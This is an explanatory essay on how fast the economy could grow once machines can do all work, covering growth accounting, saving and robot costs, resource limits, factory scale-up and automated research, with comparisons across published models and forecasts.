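# How fast the economy could grow after full automation, and what could keep growth low

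## What is being forecast, and how growth rates compound

Economists and AI researchers have tried to estimate how fast the economy would grow if machines could do all the work that people now do. Their estimates of the fastest yearly growth range from a few per cent, roughly the current world rate, to more than 100%, at which output would double in less than a year. The argument for faster growth is that a shortage of workers now limits it. An economy can use part of its output to build more machines, but it cannot build more workers, and without more workers each extra machine adds less. Machines that could replace workers would remove that limit. Forecasters disagree about how much growth would then rise, partly because they are forecasting different quantities, or the same quantity under different conditions.

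### Output and the inputs that produce it

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation, and gross world product (GWP) is the real GDP of the whole world. Tom Davidson, writing for the foundation Open Philanthropy, equivalently describes GWP as the number of people in the world multiplied by their average income, since whatever one person spends on goods and services becomes income for someone else. GWP can therefore grow because the population grows or because average income rises. Growth per person counts only the rise in average income.

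Haircuts and laptops have no common unit, so statisticians compute real growth by averaging the growth in each good's quantity, weighted by that good's current share of spending. This is called chain-weighted growth. Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, gives an example in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026): if a good takes 20% of consumer spending, producing 1% more of it adds 0.2% to real consumption. The weights change as spending shifts, which is one reason real GDP can be a poor guide to prosperity when technology changes a great deal.

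Growth models explain output by its inputs. A common simple version is

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

where Y is output, L is labour, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and A is total factor productivity, or TFP. TFP is output per unit of all inputs combined, and it rises when the same workers with the same equipment produce more. It is the usual measure of technology. The exponent of 0.7 is the one that Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use for labour. If firms pay each input what its last unit adds to output, the exponents are also the shares of national income: 70% goes to workers (the labour share) and 30% to the owners of capital (the capital share). Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, work with a capital share of 33%, which is close enough.

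For small changes, output growth is roughly TFP growth plus the weighted growth rates of labour and capital. Suppose labour grows by 1% in a year, capital by 3% and TFP by 1.4%. Output then grows by 1.4 + (0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × 3), or about 3%.

An accumulable input is one that people can increase by investing output. Machines are accumulable, but land is not. Labour in a modern economy is not accumulable either, because richer societies have not responded to higher output by having more children. In the formula above, doubling the machines while the number of workers stays fixed raises output by only 23%, and raising it another 23% requires doubling the machines again. Doubling both workers and machines doubles output. If machines can replace workers, labour becomes accumulable too, so growth depends heavily on whether they can.

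The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below one, the scarcer input limits output, however plentiful the other becomes. The formula above assumes a value of exactly one between labour and capital, and Trammell and Korinek put today's value at one or lower.

### Machines that can do the work and machines that do it

Full automation means that machines can do every economically valuable task at least as well and as cheaply as people. Strictly, this definition only covers ability, so it could be met before any firm has bought the machines.

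People find that distinction hard to keep in mind. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. They asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. They told both groups to consider "feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore work where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, a gap of about 70 years between two nearly identical events. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. The respondents who forecast occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them more cautious. Some may also have read "full automation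 of labor" as requiring actual adoption, despite the instructions. If so, the same confusion probably affects forecasts of growth after full automation.

Output depends on what machines actually do. In the model behind *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), a firm gives a task to a machine once the machine's cost for that task is no higher than the worker's. People may keep doing a task long after a machine can do it, because using the machine is not yet profitable, the equipment it needs is missing, regulation restricts its use, or customers want a person. The diffusion lag is the time between a technology becoming usable and its wide, effective use. Throughout that lag, an economy could meet the "can do" definition of full automation while people still did half the work.

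Many forecasts use neither condition and instead count years from the arrival of "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. Trammell and Korinek define AGI as the ability to perform all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical. In those occupations, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A system could meet this definition even if no robot could rewire a house and people were still cheaper for much office work. So a forecast of modest growth five years after AGI may reflect an expectation that robots will come late, and may imply very little about growth once machines can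 do everything.

### Peaks, averages and permanent rates

The peak growth rate is the highest growth of real output in any single year after full automation. It can be far above the average for the surrounding years. If output grows by 30% in one year and by 3% in each of the next four, the five-year average is 7.9%. Two forecasters who agree on that path could report growth rates almost four times apart if one gives the peak and the other gives the five-year average.

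Some forecasting questions are about peak growth and others are about average growth. Barnett's question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow*, is about the peak, specifically whether world growth would reach 30% in any of the 15 years after such a development. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI* (2024) is about the world's average annual growth. Economic models often yield a permanent or "steady-state" rate, at which the economy would keep growing once it had settled down. The 18% a year that Latham-Proença uses as a benchmark for full automation is a steady-state rate. A permanent rate may be lower than the peak if growth overshoots during the transition, and models in which growth keeps accelerating have no permanent rate.

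A forecast is also a spread of probabilities. The forecaster thinks growth is as likely to be above the median as below it. The interquartile range runs from the 25th percentile to the 75th and holds the middle half of the probability. In an early snapshot of the question about growth five years after AGI, the combined forecast of 32 people had a median of 9.4% and an interquartile range of 3.9% to 23.3%. It gave a one-in-four chance of growth above 23.3% and the same chance of growth below 3.9%, a rate the world has at times come close to without AGI. The range extends much further above the median than below it, as is common in such forecasts, so the median alone is a poor summary.

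### How fast economies have grown

Income per person in the richest economies has long grown by about 2% a year. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) uses this figure for the "frontier", the country or countries with the most advanced technology and the highest incomes, usually represented by the United States. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) likewise puts US growth at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, cars and computers all arrived in that period without a lasting change in the rate.

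The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. This is faster than frontier growth per person because it also includes population growth and the faster growth of poorer countries that are catching up. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) gives an average of 3.7% for 2000 to 2019, and in October 2026 it forecast 3.1% for the year, as ABC News reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

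The fastest sustained growth on record happened in East Asia. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, refers to long stretches of about 10% a year in several countries there over the last century, and Epoch AI puts the region's peak rates at around 12%. This was catch-up growth. The technology already existed elsewhere, and these countries were held back by the time it took to build up capital. Their record is good evidence that a society can build factories, cities and power stations at that pace, but weaker evidence about the world as a whole, which has no richer neighbour to copy or buy machines from. Poorer countries also don't always catch up. Latham-Proença cites World Bank figures for 2016 to 2024 in which income per person grew by 5.3% a year in China and shrank by 0.3% a year in Sub-Saharan Africa.

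Economists call growth in world output of at least 30% a year explosive growth. No large economy has come near that rate. The threshold is a convention, chosen because it is about ten times the recent rate, and 20% growth would be just as far outside experience. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth more carefully, requiring world output in one year to exceed 130% of its highest level in all previous years. This excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 70 and it then rebounded to 95, it would grow 36% in the second year but still be lower than before the disaster. Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* uses the same kind of test with a threshold of 25%.

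Davidson illustrates growth at ten times the present rate by supposing that technological change sped up in proportion. Electrification in Britain and the United States, which took from 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years. Getting from the first commercial mobile phone in 1983 to about 3.5 billion smartphone users in 2021 would have taken four years.

Historical data offer some support for the idea that growth can change this much. In the data Davidson uses, world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Another tenfold increase would bring it to 30%. But the early figures are highly uncertain, and Davidson allows that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE. Growth in the most technologically advanced economies has not sped up for more than a century. The record makes it hard to rule out another acceleration,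 but it provides little evidence about whether automation would cause one.

### What 25 years of growth adds up to

Growth compounds because each year's increase applies to a total that already includes earlier increases. After n years at a yearly rate g, output is (1 + g)^n times its starting level, and it doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after 25 years, as a multiple of the start |
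|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.6 |
| 3% | 23 years | 2.1 |
| 5% | 14 years | 3.4 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 11 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 95 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 706 |
| 100% | 1 year | 34 million |

Even small differences in growth rates add up. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, US growth of 3.5% a year instead of 2.5% makes the economy 25% larger by 2050. At higher rates the gap is much wider, and growth of 30% a year instead of 10% makes the economy about 65 times larger over 25 years. Given the last row of the table, any forecast of growth above 100% is best read as describing a short peak.

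At these rates, the method of compounding matters. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell calculated that 25 years of 30% growth would make the economy about 700 times larger with yearly compounding and about 1,800 times larger with continuous compounding. The results differ because a continuous rate of 30% amounts to 35% over a year. The rates in the table compound yearly.

How much an economy grows by a given date depends on when fast growth starts and how long it lasts, as well as on the peak rate. An economy that grows by 3% a year for ten years and then by 30% a year for fifteen multiplies its output by 69. One that grows by 30% a year for all 25 years has the same peak rate but multiplies its output by 706. If the slow period lasts twenty of the 25 years, output multiplies by less than 7. With only one year at 30% and 24 at 3%, output reaches 2.6 times its starting level, compared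 with 2.1 times if growth stays at 3% throughout.

### The question

The central question is which forces would determine how high growth peaks, and whether any of them could keep that peak low for decades. Growth would rise further the faster machines could build more machines, and further still if automated research improved each generation of machines. Scarce land or energy could stop the rise early, and so could a bottleneck task, which limits total output because nobody can speed it up or replace it. Consumers could slow measured growth by shifting their spending towards things whose production improves slowly, which economists call the Baumol effect. Firms might need decades to reorganise around machines that already work. Governments might ban the machines, although Erdil and Besiroglu think that holding growth down this way would generally require lasting global coordination. Some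 of these forces would lower the peak and others would only delay it, but the two can be hard to tell apart over 25 years.

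## Theory: growth when machines can build more machines

The simplest case to analyse is an economy in which machines do all the work and technology doesn't improve. Robots can still build more robots and the factories and power stations they need. The economy's growth rate depends on how much of its output people reinvest and how long a machine takes to produce output worth as much as itself.

### Growth from saving alone

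Suppose people save a fraction s of output (Y) and spend it on new machines, while a fraction d of the existing machines (K) wears out each year. The stock of machines then grows by sY − dK a year. Dividing by K gives its growth rate:

growth = s × (Y/K) − d

Automation affects growth by changing output per unit of capital (Y/K). With a fixed workforce, Y/K falls as machines are added, and growth fades unless technology keeps improving. If machines do all the work, twice as many machines produce twice as much, so Y/K stays constant and output keeps growing at the same rate as the stock of machines.

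If capital depreciates by 5% a year, the saving rate is 25%, and yearly output equals a third of the capital stock, growth is 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or about 3% a year. Doubling the saving rate to 50% raises growth to about 12%. If each unit of capital also produces twice as much, growth reaches about 28%.

The 3% growth in the first example is about as fast as the world economy already grows. With those numbers, full automation would let growth continue without inventions or extra workers, but it would not speed growth up. Faster growth would require more saving, or machines that cost less relative to what they produce.

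Trammell and Korinek describe Y/K, the ratio of output to capital, in this setting as the number of machines that a machine can build per year. They conclude that automating production would greatly raise growth and push workers' share of income towards zero, unless people save very little or machines reproduce slowly. They also argue that full automation does not require a sudden fall in the price of robots. If firms can build a robot that does all human work, at any price, ordinary growth will eventually lift wages above that price and firms will start buying robots.

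Consumption can grow more slowly than the stock of machines. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy where machines can build more machines unaided, but making consumer goods still requires human workers, with capital and labor combined according to the standard Cobb-Douglas formula. Consumption then grows at capital's share times the growth rate of capital. With a capital share of 33% and a machine stock growing by 28% a year, consumption grows by about 9% a year. They set this case aside because it requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of exactly one.

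### What a machine worker costs

When Y/K is one-third, the average piece of capital takes three years to produce its own value. If it took six months, Y/K would be 2, and a saving rate of 25% would give growth of 45% a year. The growth rate therefore depends heavily on the price of a robot compared with the value of its work.

Damon Binder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving assumes in his series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a mass-produced humanoid robot would cost $30,000. Humanoids now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but manufacturers make very few of them. A $30,000 robot working almost nonstop at $30 an hour would produce about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. The payback for the whole economy would be much slower, because a robot also needs tools, electricity, materials and a building to work in.

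Erdil and Besiroglu apply the same reasoning to a digital workforce. Their model uses the standard formula and holds TFP constant, but it lets AI systems supply the labour. Investors divide their money between AI workers and ordinary capital. Output then grows by more than 30% a year if

cost per AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

To estimate that cost, they use researcher Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second. At the chip prices they use, enough hardware to match it costs about $15,000. The saving rate that satisfies the condition depends on this cost.

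| Cost of an AI system that replaces one worker | Saving rate needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|
| $1,500 | 4% |
| $15,000 | 20% |
| $50,000 | 46% |
| $150,000 | 100% |

A saving rate of 20% is ordinary for a Western country. But if matching the brain takes 10^16 calculations a second, which Carlsmith's range allows, the chips would cost $150,000 and people would have to invest everything they produce. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth looks unlikely in that case at current chip prices, but they expect those prices to keep halving every two and a half years or so, which would cut the cost tenfold in a little over eight years.

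The $15,000 estimate excludes robot bodies, so it fits office work better than construction. It also ignores how a surge in demand would affect chip prices. The condition treats depreciation as negligible, which is optimistic for computer hardware. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that depreciation of about 30% a year would double the required saving rate to 40%, a level that some East Asian countries have reached. However, the $15,000 may be too high because it assumes that each AI worker needs computing around the clock. Binder counts only the roughly 2,000 hours a year that a person works, and arrives at about $3,300 of data-centre capital per worker replaced.

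Erdil and Besiroglu describe a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which machines first replace people in the tasks where their advantage over people is greatest, and later in most jobs. Growth rises from 4.3% a year to about 40%, roughly the rate at which computing capacity was improving. Hanson's machines therefore improve every year, and this improvement determines the final growth rate more than saving does.

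### How much people would save

So far the saving rate has been a free choice, but it should depend on what saving earns. Someone who saves a dollar gives up a dollar of consumption now and gets it back next year with a return. Saving more is worthwhile until next year's extra dollar is worth so much less than today's that the return only just makes up for it. A later dollar is worth less partly because people are impatient and partly because they will be richer by then. At the balance point, the return equals impatience plus θ times growth, so

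growth = (return − impatience) / θ

Here θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When consumption rises by 1%, the value of one more dollar falls by θ%. If consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to people at θ = 1 and a quarter as much at θ = 2.

With a return of 30% and impatience of 2% a year, growth is 14% if θ is 2 and 28% if θ is 1. Binder cites estimates of θ between about 1 and 2, and a survey of more than 200 economists in which the most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35. A θ of 1.35 would give growth of about 21%.

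These growth rates require a great deal of saving. If machines produce everything and 5% of them wear out each year, a return of 30% means Y/K is 0.35. By the first formula, people must then save 54% of output for growth of 14%, and 94% for growth of 28%. A saving rate of 94% is hard to believe for a whole society, but easier to believe for a small group that owns most of the machines and cannot spend more than a fraction of its income.

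Who receives the income may therefore matter as much as θ. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages save less than people who live mainly on capital, so automation could raise saving by shifting income toward capital owners. In other models they review, automation could lower saving, because retired people own much of the capital and are spending it down. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study a problem that could come earlier, when part of the money for new machines still comes from workers' savings and automation can shrink the wages that those savings come from. They call it "breakaway" when saving out of machine income is enough to pay for further automation. Before that point, automating too fast could reduce the savings needed to finance more automation.

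Rivalry between countries could push saving up, because a government that feared its neighbour might not let households decide how much to save. Binder gives the example of two equally large countries whose output would grow at a continuous rate of 80% a year if they reinvested all of it. If one does so and the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much as the second after two years.

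Korinek and Suh (2024) combine machine costs and automation in one model, which Cunningham (2025) summarises in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. The model's tasks require different amounts of computation, and machines take over the easier ones first. If machines reach the hardest human task within 20 years, growth rises about tenfold to 18% a year, while wages fall by about 85%. Latham-Proença's benchmark for full automation gives the same steady-state growth rate. If machines reach the hardest task in only five years, output doubles every four years, growing about 19% a year. These similar results suggest that the speed of automation mostly determines when fast growth starts, while saving and the productivity of machines determine how fast it is. By the first formula, 18% growth with 5% depreciation requires a saving rate of about 35% if Y/K is two-thirds, and about 70% if Y/K stays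 at one-third.

### Land, energy and minerals

Robots cannot build more land. Trammell and Korinek add it to their model as an input with a constant share of income. If land earns 5% and machines earn the rest,

Y = A × K^0.95 × land^0.05

Output growth is then TFP growth plus 0.95 times the growth of machines. In the long run machines and output grow at the same rate, so TFP growth must equal 5% of that rate. TFP growth of 1% a year therefore supports output growth of 1% / 0.05, or 20%. In today's economy, where capital earns about 33% of income and labour cannot be accumulated, the same calculation gives 1% / 0.67, or 1.5%. Without TFP growth, the shortage of land eventually stops growth.

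The 20% figure depends heavily on the fixed input's share of income. Long-run growth would be 10% if that share were 10%, and 5% if it were 20%. Growth also takes a very long time to reach its long-run rate. With the original numbers (a saving rate of 25%, depreciation of 5% and a Y/K of one-third) and TFP growth of 1%, the economy grows by about 4% in the first year and is still growing by only about 6% after 25 years, because Y/K must triple before growth reaches 20%. An economy that starts with very cheap robots initially grows faster than 20%, and its growth rate then slowly falls. Over a few decades, the price of robots and the saving rate affect growth much more than land's share does.

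The model also assumes that natural resources' share of income stays at 5%. If no amount of machinery could make up for scarce resources, their share would rise towards 100% and growth would stop. Trammell and Korinek think that this is a long way off. Natural resources account for less than 5% of income today, with no clear upward trend, and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. Erdil and Besiroglu are more cautious about energy and estimate that its use could grow about a thousandfold. They estimate that urban and built-up land covers about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land.

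That leaves room for output to grow roughly a hundredfold even if each unit of output still uses as much land as it does now. That would take about 17.5 years at 30% growth a year, and less than seven years at 100%. Limits of this size would therefore allow a period of explosive growth but eventually end it.

An unforeseen limit might constrain growth sooner. Erdil and Besiroglu note that growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the agricultural era and that one new bottleneck, slow population growth, appeared along the way. From this they estimate a 40% chance that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold. This estimate is weak because it is based on one event, and they settle on a substantially lower probability after examining land, energy and capital individually.

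For minerals, the main worry is that miners will have to dig up poorer ore. According to the appendix to the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, iron and aluminium are plentiful, but copper ore has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% now. In an economy ten times larger, miners would be working ore of about 0.15%. Near 0.1%, the copper no longer forms separate grains, and extracting it could take hundreds of times more energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, although the cables and motors are bulkier. Mining is also such a small part of the economy that Binder expects more expensive metals to slow growth only slightly.

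Oil is scarcer, and Binder estimates that building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains. Switching to solar power with batteries would lengthen the economy's doubling time from about 11 months to about 18. That calculation includes only four hours of battery storage. A reader objected that this is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, so the slowdown is probably larger.

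O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) raise an environmental objection in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. Economic activity has remained closely tied to energy and material use, and when industry becomes more efficient, people tend to produce and consume more. O'Neill and colleagues expect explosive growth to overwhelm efficiency gains, with potentially catastrophic environmental effects. This is a strong reason for governments to restrict such growth, but it doesn't show that the growth is physically impossible or how long governments could maintain restrictions.

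### How fast factories and robots could double

A single figure for Y/K leaves out what it takes to make each kind of machine. A steelworks needs ore, electricity and rolling mills, and a rolling mill needs steel. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, models these links using official US tables for 2017 that record what about 400 industries buy from one another, together with data on their buildings and equipment. Binder replaces the workers with robots and computers and keeps every production method as it was in 2017. He then uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which such a system can expand if it reinvests everything, and concludes that physical output could double about once a year.

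The table converts the series' results to yearly growth. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Assumption | Factories keep their present hours | Factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 84% | 134% |
| Robots and computers cost money | 75% | 120% |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 67% | 101% |
| Equipment takes 1 month to install, buildings 6 | 57% | 80% |
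| People consume part of the output | 26% | 38% |

Consumption makes the largest difference to growth. Construction time matters more as growth gets faster, because capital tied up in an unfinished factory produces nothing while the rest of the economy grows. If factories run day and night and nothing else causes delays, a two-year wait for buildings cuts the growth rate from 120% to 63%. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. In the tables of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time at present operating hours from 1.2 years to 2.1, although Binder writes that such an increase would not change growth significantly.

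These are growth rates of physical output, which Binder deliberately does not convert to GDP. They also describe an economy very unlike today's. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, machinery would rise from about 1% of US output to 17%, and construction from 5% to about 20%. Real GDP weights each good by its share of spending, so the growth rates in the table are not forecasts of peak GDP growth.

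Getting to that mix takes time, because the United States makes few of the machines that make other machines. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this transition, using energy production as a stand-in for the size of the economy. If people save half of output, new capital takes six months to come into use, and factories run day and night, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. Growth averages about 17% a year over the first doubling and 35% over the second. In the model, a planner chooses the best investments from the first day. Real investors would probably hesitate and make mistakes, although an economy on the verge of full automation might already have built much of the industry it needed.

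Growth could also be faster than the table suggests. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes firms can change their methods without inventing anything. They could do without offices and driver's cabs, bring average plants closer to the standard of the best, and build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. They could also return to methods from 1947, which used more labour and less capital and would suit an economy with cheap robots. With these changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling every four to eight months before accounting for consumption, though Binder says several of the effects behind this estimate are uncertain.

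Evidence from factories suggests a slower start. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They distrust this trend because most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Production of robotic arms, an established product, was about 570,000 a year and doubling only every eight years.

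They also looked at how quickly industries responded to sudden demand in wartime. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year once it began. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. If demand for robots rose as suddenly, production of established robot types could double every 10 to 16 months. Governments could redirect whole industries in these emergencies, but a robot able to do most manual work would attract far more money than any of those wartime products did.

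New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's speed into force at a joint. Current production of reducers would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought them. Denain and Rivière consider production of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030 if demand takes off at the end of 2027. Binder assumes that one robot working around the clock replaces about four people. At that rate, building 10 million robots a year would add the equivalent of 40 million workers annually, about a quarter of the US labour force.

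Denain and Rivière assume human factory workers throughout and mostly leave out robots that build robots, which they expect to matter only after large numbers are in use. Their estimates therefore apply to the first few years and provide little evidence about whether yearly doublings could follow. Binder's model reaches about 20 million robots in the fourth year, which is broadly consistent with their estimates, but the hundreds of millions it reaches by the eighth year can't be checked against them.

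Computer chips may be the weakest point in the argument for yearly doublings. Chip plants are complex, need highly specialised equipment and take a long time to build. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that chip production could hold back everything else, if not in the first doubling then by the fourth. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital needed and that investors could make up for long waits by building more plants at once. But Binder admitted to not having studied the industry in detail. Tables that average many products together could easily miss such a bottleneck.

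## Theory: growth when research is automated too

So far, we have assumed that technology either stands still or improves at a fixed rate. But machines that can do all the work can also do research. Better technology then raises output, part of the extra output pays for more machine researchers, and they improve technology further. This loop could make growth speed up year after year, but only if it outweighs the tendency of each discovery to make the next one harder.

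### How research effort becomes growth

Most models of AI and growth use a rule that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

g_A = a × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here g_A is the yearly growth rate of technology (TFP), R is research effort, A is the level of technology, and a is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, because researchers partly repeat each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, every 1% improvement in technology cuts the growth that a given research effort produces by about 3%. Growth therefore stays constant only if research effort rises by β/λ per cent for each 1% improvement in technology.

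Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated this ratio for the United States. They divided spending on research and other intellectual property by the wages of college-educated men to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has fallen by a little under half, so growth per researcher has fallen 41-fold. With TFP growing by about 1.5% a year and growth per researcher shrinking by about 5% a year, they put β at 3.4, assuming that λ is 1. Trammell and Korinek, citing the paper's 2020 version, take β/λ to be about 3.

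The ratio varies greatly between industries. Bloom and colleagues estimate it at about 4 to 7 for corn and soybeans but only 0.2 for computer chips. Chip density grew by 35% a year while research effort rose 18-fold over four decades.

The ratio for the whole economy may also be too high. Trammell and Korinek cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that research drew in less able people as it expanded. Correcting for this lowers the ratio to about 1.7, although Bloom and colleagues' wage adjustment should already capture part of the effect. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell described another explanation, from the economist James Bessen and a co-author. In their account, companies increasingly spend research money on taking customers from one another, which adds little to output. If so, ideas may not have become harder to find at all, and growth could accelerate more easily than the ratio of 3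 implies.

### The condition for acceleration

Suppose machines do all the research and society spends a constant share of output on it, so that R rises in proportion to output. Let α be the accumulable share, meaning the exponent on all the inputs that people can increase by investing. Today α is the capital share, about 0.3. Leaving out the fixed inputs, output is Y = A × K^α. If capital also rises in proportion to output (written ∝), then

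K ∝ A × K^α, so K ∝ A^(1/(1−α))

Output and research effort rise by the same power of A. Putting R ∝ A^(1/(1−α)) into Jones's rule gives

g_A ∝ A^(λ/(1−α) − β)

Growth speeds up as technology improves if the exponent is positive, which means

λ/(1−α) > β

A 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%. The extra output pays for more capital, which raises output again, and so on, for a total increase of 1/(1−α)%. Research effort rises by the same percentage. Growth accelerates if this exceeds the β/λ% needed to make up for ideas getting harder to find. If β/λ is 3, α must exceed two-thirds.

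| Accumulable share (α) | Extra research effort after technology improves by 1% | Growth, if 3% is needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4% | Fades unless population grows |
| 50% | 2% | Fades unless population grows |
| 67% | 3% | Stays constant |
| 80% | 5% | Accelerates |
| 95% | 20% | Accelerates |
| 100% | No limit | Accelerates |

Erdil and Besiroglu get nearly the same threshold, 0.68. The threshold would be 0.71 with a ratio of 3.4, but only 0.4 with the ratio that Ekerdt and Wu's correction implies.

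An economy could pass the threshold well before machines could do everything. To raise α from 0.3 to two-thirds, machines that already did all the research would also have to take over production work that now earns a little more than half of all wages. Korinek and Suh reach a similar result in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), where growth begins to accelerate without limit once the automation of research and production passes a certain level. But the estimate of half of all wages assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks. If the elasticity is lower, the remaining human tasks take a growing share of income as machines become plentiful, and α can fall back below the threshold.

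Under full automation α is 1, and growth accelerates however high β is, because any improvement in technology raises the rate at which machines build more machines. If 5% of income still goes to land and other natural resources, α is 0.95. A 1% improvement in technology then leads to 20% more research effort, far more than the 3% needed.

Automating research alone has a weaker effect because α stays at 0.3, but it could still cause a burst of growth. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The combined capacity of Nvidia chips in use has been doubling about every ten months.

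If research effort rose tenfold and then stayed there, with λ at 1 and β at 3, technology growth would jump from 1.5% a year to 15%, then fall back to 1.5% over 20 years. Technology would by then be 2.2 times its starting level. Trammell and Korinek add that this burst of growth could have permanent effects if the new researchers used it to develop machines that could do the rest of the work.

Research alone could also be enough to make growth accelerate if it relied mainly on chips and software, where new ideas are getting harder to find more slowly than in other fields. The computing needed for a given AI capability has halved roughly every year, while the number of AI researchers has grown slightly more slowly than software efficiency has. This suggests that β/λ is below 1 for software, so AI systems that improved their own software could set off accelerating progress without any new hardware.

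Tadepalli (2026) tests this possibility in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, using a version of Jones's rule in which AI never takes over the last few research tasks. Progress accelerates only if AI systems keep expanding the share of tasks they can do and keep getting more research out of each unit of computing. The share of tasks seems to be growing fast enough. The measure of efficiency must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate, and Tadepalli estimates it at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Acceleration occurs in 49% of the simulations.

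That result concerns the quality of AI software, which could improve enormously before economic output does. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) links software to the rest of the economy. In the model, advances in one field of research help the others, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

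### Davidson's case for 30% growth

Much of the debate about 30% growth goes back to Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. The foundation wanted to know when AI might transform the economy, which Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had defined as raising world growth to 20–30% a year. She had put the chance of this happening by 2100 at about 80%. Davidson examined whether economics gave good reason to dismiss such a high probability.

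The main argument for accelerating growth is historical. For most of history, more output meant more food and so more people. More people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. Because extra output could increase labour, capital and technology, growth could accelerate. From about 1880, people in developed countries began to have fewer children as they got richer. Extra output then raised incomes instead of the population, which broke the loop, and growth became steady. If machines could replace workers, extra output could again add labour, which would restore the loop.

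Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a curve to world output since 10,000 BCE, and it reaches infinity by 2047. Davidson does not accept this as a forecast because the curve assumes that population still rises with output. Models of this kind also predict faster growth after 1900 than occurred, as one would expect if population had stopped rising with output.

The claim that larger populations caused faster progress has weaker support from evidence than from theory. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had long been isolated from one another and found that they ranked in the same order by technology in 1500 as by population in 10,000 BCE. Chance alone would produce this match only once in 120 times. However, Davidson notes that Eurasia may have started with better plants and animals to domesticate, which could explain both its large population and its technology.

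Most papers on very long-run growth instead explain the acceleration as a one-time change around the Industrial Revolution. The ancient figures are too uncertain to show which explanation is right, and growth around the Industrial Revolution was faster than Roodman's model predicts. A one-time change gives less reason to expect another acceleration but does not rule one out.

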